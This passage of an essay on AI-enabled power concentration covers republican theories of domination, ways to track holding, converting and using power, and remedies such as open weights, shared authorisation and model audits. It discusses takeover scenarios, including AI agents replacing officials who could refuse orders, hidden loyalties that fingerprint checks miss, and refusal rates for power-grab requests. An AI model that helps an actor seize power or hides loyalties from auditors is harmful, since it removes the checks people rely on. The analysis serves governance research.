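Their distinction would apply to AI companies that act together. Suppose three developers make all the best models, and a hospital could manage if it lost access to one developer's models but not if it lost access to all three. If the developers have no way to coordinate, they do not dominate the hospital as a group. If they set up a joint procedure for cutting off dangerous customers, and nobody outside can overrule it, then they dominate the hospital even if they created the procedure for excellent reasons and have never used it.

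Simpson also points out that a law restrains a master only if judges and police officers enforce it, and they have wills of their own. Simpson remarks that machines may one day protect people without depending on anyone's will, but AI systems would still depend on their holders' will as long as the holders can retrain them.

### A company that uses the best model well

Suppose one company holds the strongest AI model. It charges fair prices, helps hospitals find new treatments and has never cut off a customer to get its way. Having the model does not by itself amount to domination, because weights are only a resource. Republican theorists would ask whose basic liberties the company could interfere with, and whether anything besides its goodwill prevents it from doing so.

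How dangerous unused power is depends on what people use the model for. A novelist who lost access would have to write her own dialogue again, which would be an inconvenience. But if employers, banks and benefits offices all relied on the model to decide whom to accept, the company could keep someone from getting a job, a loan or benefits. Close rivals would reduce its power over customers who could switch, but they would help a job applicant much less, because the employer chooses the model.

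Seth Lazar describes three ways AI can increase such power. It can increase its degree, as when a lender's software disables a car after a missed payment, whereas a debt collector might never have turned up. It can widen its scope, because people come to rely on AI for decisions they used to make alone. It can also concentrate power. *Automatic Authorities* gives the example of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The head of the company that makes it can influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions, which no individual could do before without going through legislatures and courts.

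Lazar thinks power over others can be objectionable even when it is used for good ends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed the system that let phones warn people about infected contacts. They chose a design that protected privacy but did not help human contact tracers. Lazar argues that even if they struck the right balance, public health authorities in democracies should have made that decision.

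Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, understands liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. He is not a republican, however, and considers it neither possible nor desirable to eliminate every possibility of interference. He also objects that power over people threatens their equality and their ability to govern themselves together. A good enough result may outweigh these objections, but answering them fully requires the right people to use the power in the right way.

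Stead and Hobbs write that AI-derived power does harm only when someone uses it to disempower others. This need not contradict the republicans, because a person can be wronged without being harmed. Someone who reads a stranger's diary and puts it back has wronged its owner, even if she never finds out and nothing comes of it. But a republican would add that people who can do as they like only with a company's permission have already lost some of their power.

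The positions give the following answers about the company.

| Position | Is its unused power a wrong in itself? | Does the risk of later misuse matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Lovett and Pettit | Yes, if it could interfere in basic liberties and only goodwill stops it | Yes, as a separate concern |
| Carter and Kramer | Not as a loss of freedom, if it is certain never to interfere | Yes, because freedom depends on the probability |
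| Simpson | Not if its people have enough virtue | Yes, because that virtue may fail |
| Kolodny | Not on the company's part, since only a person can be someone's superior, though its executives might be | Yes, but it is not what makes people inferior |
| Lazar | Presumably, unless the right people hold it and limits bind them | Yes, because liberty includes protection from risk |
| Stead and Hobbs | It does no harm until the company uses it to disempower people | Yes, because the power could later do so |

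There can also be a risk without a wrong. A developer that will probably have an overwhelmingly strong model next year may be very dangerous, but it does not yet dominate anyone. Pettit distinguishes between an agent's ability to interfere now and the possibility that some agent will become able to. He also holds that agents must know about their means of interfering in order to dominate. If a company has trained a model that could break into every bank, but has not yet tested it and does not know the model can do this, there is a serious risk but no domination.

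### How much does unused power predict?

None of these arguments establishes how likely the company is to misuse its power later. Power may go unused, but goodwill may not last as long as the power does. Lazar points to Twitter, where a change of owner in 2022 showed how easily the intentions of whoever runs a platform can change.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance each year that people who would misuse the model take control of the company, and nothing could stop them. The chance that this happens at least once in 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If an outside check would stop 95% of such people, the annual chance of successful misuse falls to 0.1%, and the chance over 20 years to about 2%. Somebody who cares only about probability may therefore want the same checks as a republican. They would disagree if the company could somehow guarantee its good behaviour for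 ever. Carter and Kramer would then see no loss of freedom, but Pettit would still object.

Much of what AI companies offer as restraint, including Anthropic's 14-day wait and METR's access, depends on the companies' goodwill. Lovett and Pettit agree with Simpson that self-restraint does not remove domination. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a harder case because the founders do not simply control it. Some republicans think that people subject to power must control that power themselves, directly or indirectly, and customers have no say over the trust. Others accept suitable legal constraints or control by allies, and might count the trust as a check if it could really overrule the founders and had to answer for how it treated the public.

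A government could impose a stronger check, but Pettit warns that a state able to protect people from domination can probably dominate them too. If an official could close the company at will, the hospitals would depend on the official's goodwill as well as the company's. Anthropic's complaint about the secretary of war's power over contractors is similar. If the complaint is right, republicans in Pettit's sense would want courts or Congress to be able to overrule him, even if he never labels another company a supply chain risk.

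## Should threat models track holding and using power separately?

Anyone who wants to limit a developer's unused power, whether because it wrongs people now or because somebody may misuse it later, first has to find out how much there is. A threat model can give each actor a single score, or it can record separately what the actor holds, what it could bring about and what it does. Two recent proposals move towards separate records, though both mix up these three things at important points.

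### Two schemes on paper

Stead and Hobbs divide extreme power concentration into three components: AI helps an actor acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes entrenched. Disempowering people is clearly an exercise of power. Acquisition is harder to classify, because Stead and Hobbs define power as an ability to secure outcomes, which is a capacity, but most of what they list under acquisition is resources, such as better models or more chips. As evidence they cite Nvidia's 83% share of AI chip sales by value in early 2026 and TSMC's share of around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. They discuss converting resources into power mainly where an actor combines AI with some other advantage, as when a government adds it to an existing security apparatus.

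Stead and Hobbs classify a leader's replacement of generals, officials and senior executives with loyal AI systems as entrenchment, but it can also involve conversion. These systems would help him stay in office, but they might also give him a capacity he never had before. The Moscow coup of 1991 failed at the start, when soldiers refused to attack, and a leader with AI soldiers might not face that refusal. An analyst who looked for this only at the entrenchment stage would notice it late. Splitting acquisition into holding and conversion, and keeping entrenchment as a fourth stage, could fix the scheme. Entrenchment would stay separate because it concerns whether people can later reverse a result, not whether somebody could bring it about.

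The AI Power Disparity Index treats each relation between two actors separately. It has six entries for A's power over B: Dahl's base, means, scope and amount (which the index calls degree), plus the costs to A and to B. The designers start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. These form 12 one-way relations, which require 72 entries. The designers also mention dividing the technology sector into ten actors, which would produce 13 actors, 156 relations and at least 936 entries.

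The costs are a useful addition, because whether the hospital-software firm gives in to its developer depends on what complying and refusing would each cost it. But the proposal describes the cost to B as the cost of complying in one place and the cost of refusing in another. The index needs both, because A's power over B increases with the cost of refusing and decreases with the cost of complying.

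Its designers say they limit the index to "episodic" power, which somebody exercises, and leave out "dispositional" power, which an actor has whether or not it does anything. The entries don't fit this description, because scope and degree cover what A could get B to do, and no entry records whether A has tried. Yet the designers infer their main trend, the technology sector's growing power, from changes in resources. One of these changes, the wide availability of capable models, could just as well reduce a particular developer's power, as happened when the hospital-software firm found a substitute. The entries for degree would show whether a developer had gained or lost power, but the designers leave them empty.

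The 2025 proposal is a plan for an index. An OECD handbook divides building an index into ten steps, and the proposal concentrates on the first, the theoretical framework. Its designers want to choose the indicators through a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers, and answer again until their opinions settle. Stead and Hobbs describe themselves as "at the beginning" of their work and have not published scores with their framework either. Another index may follow. According to the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, one of the 13 projects the nonprofit has funded will measure how AI enables power concentration under every type of government, including mature democracies.

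A Delphi process is feasible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one with 272 experts, who put power centralisation among the five AI risks with the most severe expected harms over the next five years, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. But the study's definition of this risk mixes power with resources ("concentration of power and resources"), and some of the experts did the same. One thought the weight of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an American share index, showed that centralisation had already happened. Market value is a resource, so this is the vehicle fallacy again. Another said that the three largest AI companies gain power from their data and sell the data to the government, which uses it for surveillance. This answer is much more useful because it sets out separate steps, each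 of which might not happen or could be prevented.

### Multiplying three chances

An invented calculation shows what a single score can leave out. Actor A is a cloud company with an enormous stock of chips. Actor B is a president's office with fewer chips but an obedient police force. For each actor, an analyst estimates the chances that it will hold enough compute and models to matter, that it could convert them into control over people who resist, and that it would use this control to disempower them. Each later estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

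| Actor | Holds the resource | Can convert it | Uses it to disempower others | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the company | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| B, the president's office | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.036 |
| A after automation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.036 |

Ranking the two by what they hold makes the company look three times as dangerous as the president's office, but on all three estimates together the president's office is eight times as dangerous. If banks, ministries and police forces replaced most of their staff with AI agents that the company runs and can redirect, the company's chance of conversion would rise from 0.1 to 0.8. It would then be as dangerous as the president's office, even if it bought no more chips and its executives became no more ruthless. A count of chips would not show this change, and neither would a list of what the company has done to people, because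 it would not have done anything yet.

The separate figures also help people choose where to act. In the original case, cutting the company's chance of holding the resource by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.00005. Cutting its chance of misuse by one point lowers the risk by 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0009, which is 18 times as much. Concentrating on misuse could still be the wrong choice, since a point there might be 100 times as hard to achieve, but anyone proposing to limit chip purchases ought to explain why that is the best use of effort.

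Multiplying three invented numbers does not produce a reliable forecast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against putting every danger into one universal multiplication, because the factors that matter differ between routes. Some steps happen together, and a route may begin in the middle. For example, a president who sends armed police to seize a data centre uses legal authority and force to gain control before he holds any chips. The paper also notes that blocking one step lowers the risk from that route only, so an analyst still has to look for ways around the blocked step. I would use the steps first as a list of questions, and only then as factors to multiply.

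### Why the chances move together

Multiplying the chances is correct if each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. In practice, analysts are likely to estimate them separately, and then the answer can be badly wrong because the same facts affect several steps.

Suppose the company's chances of 0.1 and 0.05 are averages over two kinds of leadership it might have. There is a 10% chance of ambitious leaders, who would manage to convert the company's resources with probability 0.55 and, if they succeeded, would misuse the resulting power with probability 0.41. There is a 90% chance of ordinary leaders, whose probabilities are 0.05 and 0.01. The averages come out at 0.1 and 0.05 as before. But the ambitious leaders account for most of the cases in which conversion succeeds, so the risk is

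0.9 × (0.1 × 0.55 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01) = 0.0207.

This is nearly five times the original 0.0045. The analyst should have asked how likely misuse is among leaderships that have converted their resources into control over others. That probability is 0.23, because people who work hard to gain such control usually intend to use it.

A company that looks likely to misuse its chips may also end up with less power, because governments may stop it from buying more, customers may keep a second supplier, and engineers may leave. Multiplying separate averages for holding and use would then exaggerate the danger. Using power can also help someone gain more of it. For example, a president who has already frightened one developer can more easily get chips from the next. Harm can occur before power is exercised, when people comply out of fear, so an estimate of "use" has to include that compliance.

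### Chips are easier to count

There is a reasonable argument for tracking only who holds power, for instance by counting chips. If entrenchment means that nobody can reverse the result, the first use of power that everybody notices may be the decisive one, and by then it is too late to respond. The law also tends to respond late. *The Digital Gorilla* cites a survey of AI governance which found that regulators concentrate on the deployment, operation and monitoring of AI systems, and argues that concentrated power often becomes visible to the law only after design choices have reshaped institutions.

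Capacity is also hard to observe. Whether a developer is about to pull away from its rivals depends partly on how well its AI systems do AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists some good indicators, such as how many experiments AI agents run, how often they fail and how much of the code they write, but notes that this information is proprietary. Interested parties can also dispute estimates of capacity indefinitely. A company with a quarter of the world's chips can always claim that it has no power over anyone, whereas a limit on chips is easy to state and an inspector can check it.

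All three objections have some force, but an actor may exercise power in smaller ways before it disempowers a whole population. It may cut off one customer, threaten one contractor or get one agency to drop a rule. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* includes a category for monitoring such developments, because Longview expects important ones to stay secret. The category covers pressure and secret agreements between governments and developers, the actual use of AI in critical government work, and changes in companies' internal policies. Each of these could give some warning of a final seizure of power.

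Researchers who study politics and the internet already estimate capacity separately from use. The Digital Society Project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026), which documents an international survey, has one indicator for a government's capacity to filter the internet and another for how much it filters in practice. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Measuring Digital Repression in Southeast Asia* (2025) reports that Myanmar, the poorest ASEAN country in 2023, can filter and shut down the internet almost as well as Singapore, the richest. National wealth would have been a poor guide to this capacity. The article adds that a government able to block websites will not necessarily do so, which makes capacity a poor guide to use as well.

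Counts of resources are less reliable than they look. Stead and Hobbs write that three companies control more than two thirds of the world's AI compute, while Epoch AI estimated that five companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. If both figures measured the same thing, the other two companies, Meta and Oracle, would together own less than 5%, about the share that Meta's main AI laboratory alone was using. The figures probably use different definitions, but a regulator with a legal threshold at 70% would have to choose one.

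Competition economists have long been careful with such numbers. Their standard index of concentration adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500 and a single company scores 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power. A market may have become more concentrated because efficient companies won customers. The score also depends on whether shares are counted by ownership or by control. The four companies in the earlier example of a training pause, with 40%, 35%, 20% and 5% of compute, score 3,250. When A rents half of its chips to B, the score by ownership stays at 3,250, but the score by control rises to 3,850.

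Measuring power by counting compute can hide the influence that others gain by threatening it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a notional measure of national power in AI agents, expressed in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ operations a second). It also describes an Iranian threat to destroy a $30 billion data centre in the United Arab Emirates. That data centre would count fully towards the national score until it was destroyed, even if its owners and hosts were already making concessions to protect it.

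A resource count also works poorly as an alarm. The five largest owners already had 63% of AI compute in early 2024, so an alarm set at 60% would have been on ever since. It would not distinguish an ordinary month from one in which a ministry dismissed half its officials and gave their work to a single model.

I think this settles the question in favour of separate tracking, but tracking may not give enough warning. If automation can raise an actor's chance of converting chips into power from 0.1 to 0.8 within a few months, analysts may notice the change too late to act, so a limit on holdings has to be in place beforehand. One can therefore accept that chips are not power and still want to limit them because conversion could be fast, provided someone has argued that it could be.

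### What to measure

Each stage needs indicators of its own, and each indicator will go wrong in a fairly predictable way.

| Stage | Indicator | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Share of compute, by who decides how to use it | A rents half its chips to B, so they count as B's | Private contracts and double counting distort the shares |
| Capacity | What users would lose if a supplier cut them off | A hospital works without its model for a day | A short test misses what a long one would reveal |
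| Capacity | How many people could stop an order by refusing | An agency replaces 2,000 caseworkers with software and six engineers | People who could refuse may not dare to |
| Capacity | How readily models help people take power | Researchers send models standard requests | A refused user can try again or change models |
| Exercise | Threats, refusals of service and orders, with the response | A developer threatens a customer, who drops a product | Quiet compliance leaves no record |

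*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to track resources and dependence. It used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 model developers. The resulting network covers about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance, own or work with one another. It can show, for example, which companies depend on a single supplier of data or chips.

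Which organisation ranks first depends on the measure. Google has the most connections, OpenAI leads on PageRank, which gives more weight to connections with well-connected organisations, and Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps downstream. When Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by how far upstream they are in the supply of AI, TSMC came first, and the United States government, its agencies and its armed forces came near the bottom, which makes sense because they mostly buy AI from others. But the same government can stop Nvidia's exports and exclude Anthropic from defence contracts. This legal authority is also a resource, and a map of who supplies whom doesn't include it.

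The map is also limited by gaps in public documents. Cen and colleagues point out that it omits private deals, and about 80% of the relationships they recorded in any given month appear in just one document. Even widely reported deals can be uncertain. In February 2026, some news outlets reported an Nvidia investment in OpenAI of up to $100 billion, while others reported roughly $20 billion.

Connections alone do not establish dependence, since a customer may have other suppliers. A better test is to remove the supplier and see what happens. Banks and hospitals already rehearse power cuts, and they could rehearse losing a model by switching it off for a day, using the substitute, and recording which work stops and how much money is lost. Real interruptions can also provide evidence. During the nineteen days without Fable 5, a researcher could have compared the customers who moved to another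 model within hours with those who stopped work. The comparison would have been imperfect, because people who expect a service to return may wait for it, but would behave differently if they thought it was gone for good.

What models will help with is another clue to conversion. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent hundreds of requests to 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce another party's power without any gain to the user, and 23.6% of requests to take power from another party. None of the requests named a method, so the refusals were not simply reactions to the method. The models also refused more often when more people stood to lose, rejecting 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a society.

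These results are encouraging in one way, since every model refused power grabs more often than requests that only reduced someone's power. But overall refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%, and somebody planning to seize power can choose whichever sufficiently capable model refuses least. As an indicator of conversion, a threat model should therefore record that model's refusal rate rather than the average. Martorell and colleagues also note that their requests were not fully realistic and that they measured only the first answer, with the models' reasoning switched off. The most important limitation is that they measured whether a model helped but not whether the help worked, since even good advice on how to subdue a society is of little use to somebody without an army.

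Internet shutdowns again offer a precedent for tracking the exercise of power. *Shutdown tracker*, run by the digital rights organisation Access Now, combines first-hand accounts, news reports, official orders and measurements of internet traffic. Access Now warns that it may have missed some shutdowns. An AI tracker would miss far more, because a shutdown shows up in a whole region's traffic, while a developer's threat to withdraw a model may be one sentence in a meeting. Confidential reporting to a regulator or a court would help, though a customer who fears the developer may not dare to report a threat.

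Counting how often power is used has another weakness, which better reporting would not fix. If a developer made ten threats last year and none this year, it may have lost its power, or it may have become so feared that it no longer needs to threaten anybody. We have to check the entries for capacity to tell which. The lack of threats is probably a good sign if customers have since found substitutes, but probably not if they have dismissed the staff who used to do the work AI now does.

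### A remedy for each stage, and what it does to the others

80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, and says nobody yet knows what works because so few have tried anything. But the proposed remedies can be sorted by the stage they act on. Merger rules, limits on chip purchases, public data centres and open weights change who holds resources. Shared authorisation, law-following models and alternative suppliers make resources harder to convert into power. Audits, courts and disclosure deal with how that power is used.

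Sorting remedies this way shows where reducing the risk from one actor increases the risk from another, which a general call to "spread power" obscures. Open weights are the clearest case. Suppose publishing a strong model halves the company's chance of conversion in the earlier calculation, from 0.1 to 0.05, because its customers can now leave. The total risk from the company then falls from 0.0045 to 0.00225. But the president's office can download the same model. If its chance of holding what it needs rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the total risk from the president's office triples, from 0.036 to 0.108.

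With other numbers, open weights would look beneficial, for instance in a country where the president already has every model he wants and the newspapers have none. The Future of Life Institute is sceptical of open weights for two further reasons. People can remove a published model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the large technology companies grew powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives. The Institute has funded work on safeguards that survive tampering, which would reduce the first problem but not the second.

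Spreading data centres among countries raises a similar difficulty. Longview Philanthropy wants allied democracies to build more of them, so that no single country holds the compute behind advanced AI and each ally depends less on the United States. But this would also put more compute within reach of governments, which tend to turn it into exercised power more easily than companies do because they already have police forces, tax offices and armies. Longview Philanthropy also wants the democracies to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals, so its proposal would spread compute among allies while concentrating more of it in their bloc. One can defend that combination only with an argument about how the democracies would use their lead.

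Competition among AI suppliers protects customers, including governments. It stops a developer from dictating terms to a hospital, but it also let the Pentagon turn to OpenAI when Anthropic objected to the Pentagon's terms. If only one company sold frontier models, governments and hospitals alike would have to take its objections seriously. Whether more suppliers would be better therefore depends on whose capacity seems more dangerous, the developer's or the customer's.

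Requiring several people to authorise an extreme action can also block lawful orders. Suppose three officials must approve an order, each decides independently, and each would approve an unlawful order with probability 0.3 and a lawful one with probability 0.95. All three would approve about 3% of unlawful orders (0.3³) and 86% of lawful ones (0.95³), so one lawful order in seven would fail, perhaps during an attack. If any two of the three are enough, lawful orders fail less than 1% of the time, but about 22% of unlawful ones succeed. And if the president appoints all three officials, they are unlikely to decide independently. A map of research directions on the forum LessWrong argues that democracies have prevented coups mainly through legitimacy, scattered vetoes and professional norms, all of which work because a plotter needs many people to cooperate. It suggests using AI models with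 different allegiances to check one another, which could restore some of that protection if the plotter doesn't control them all.

Someone has to decide what it means for a model to follow the law. Longview Philanthropy asks whether a model should refuse an order that looks valid but that it expects a court to strike down later, and what it should do with a lawful order that would concentrate power or make later lawbreaking easier. If the model defers to whatever looks valid, a president with a friendly legislature can convert his authority into control more easily than he could through human officials, who sometimes delay even lawful orders. If it relies on its own predictions about the courts, whoever trains it gains influence over which orders the state can carry out.

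Audits can give the people who run them new resources. One proposed defence against hidden loyalties is to compute a fingerprint of a model's weights and compare it with an entry in an independent registry. A mismatch would show that somebody had swapped or altered the model after registration, but the check would not detect a hidden loyalty that its makers had trained into it beforehand. If agencies may use only registered models, the keeper of the registry can also refuse any model it dislikes. Longview Philanthropy warns applicants that such checks could become a tool for state control over training. It sees a similar danger in keeping records of how officials use AI. Inspectors and courts need those records to find abuses, but a president could also learn from them which officials had asked awkward questions. Longview therefore wants limits on what the records may be used for and judicial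 control over access to them.

Courts can repair much harm, but they need time. A company with billions of dollars in revenue, such as Anthropic, can survive months of litigation, but a claimant whose benefits stop because of an automated decision may lose her home before the first hearing, and a later ruling in her favour will not return it. A rule that payments continue until a person has heard the appeal would protect people in her position better than a stronger right to sue, because it would apply before the agency's decision took effect.
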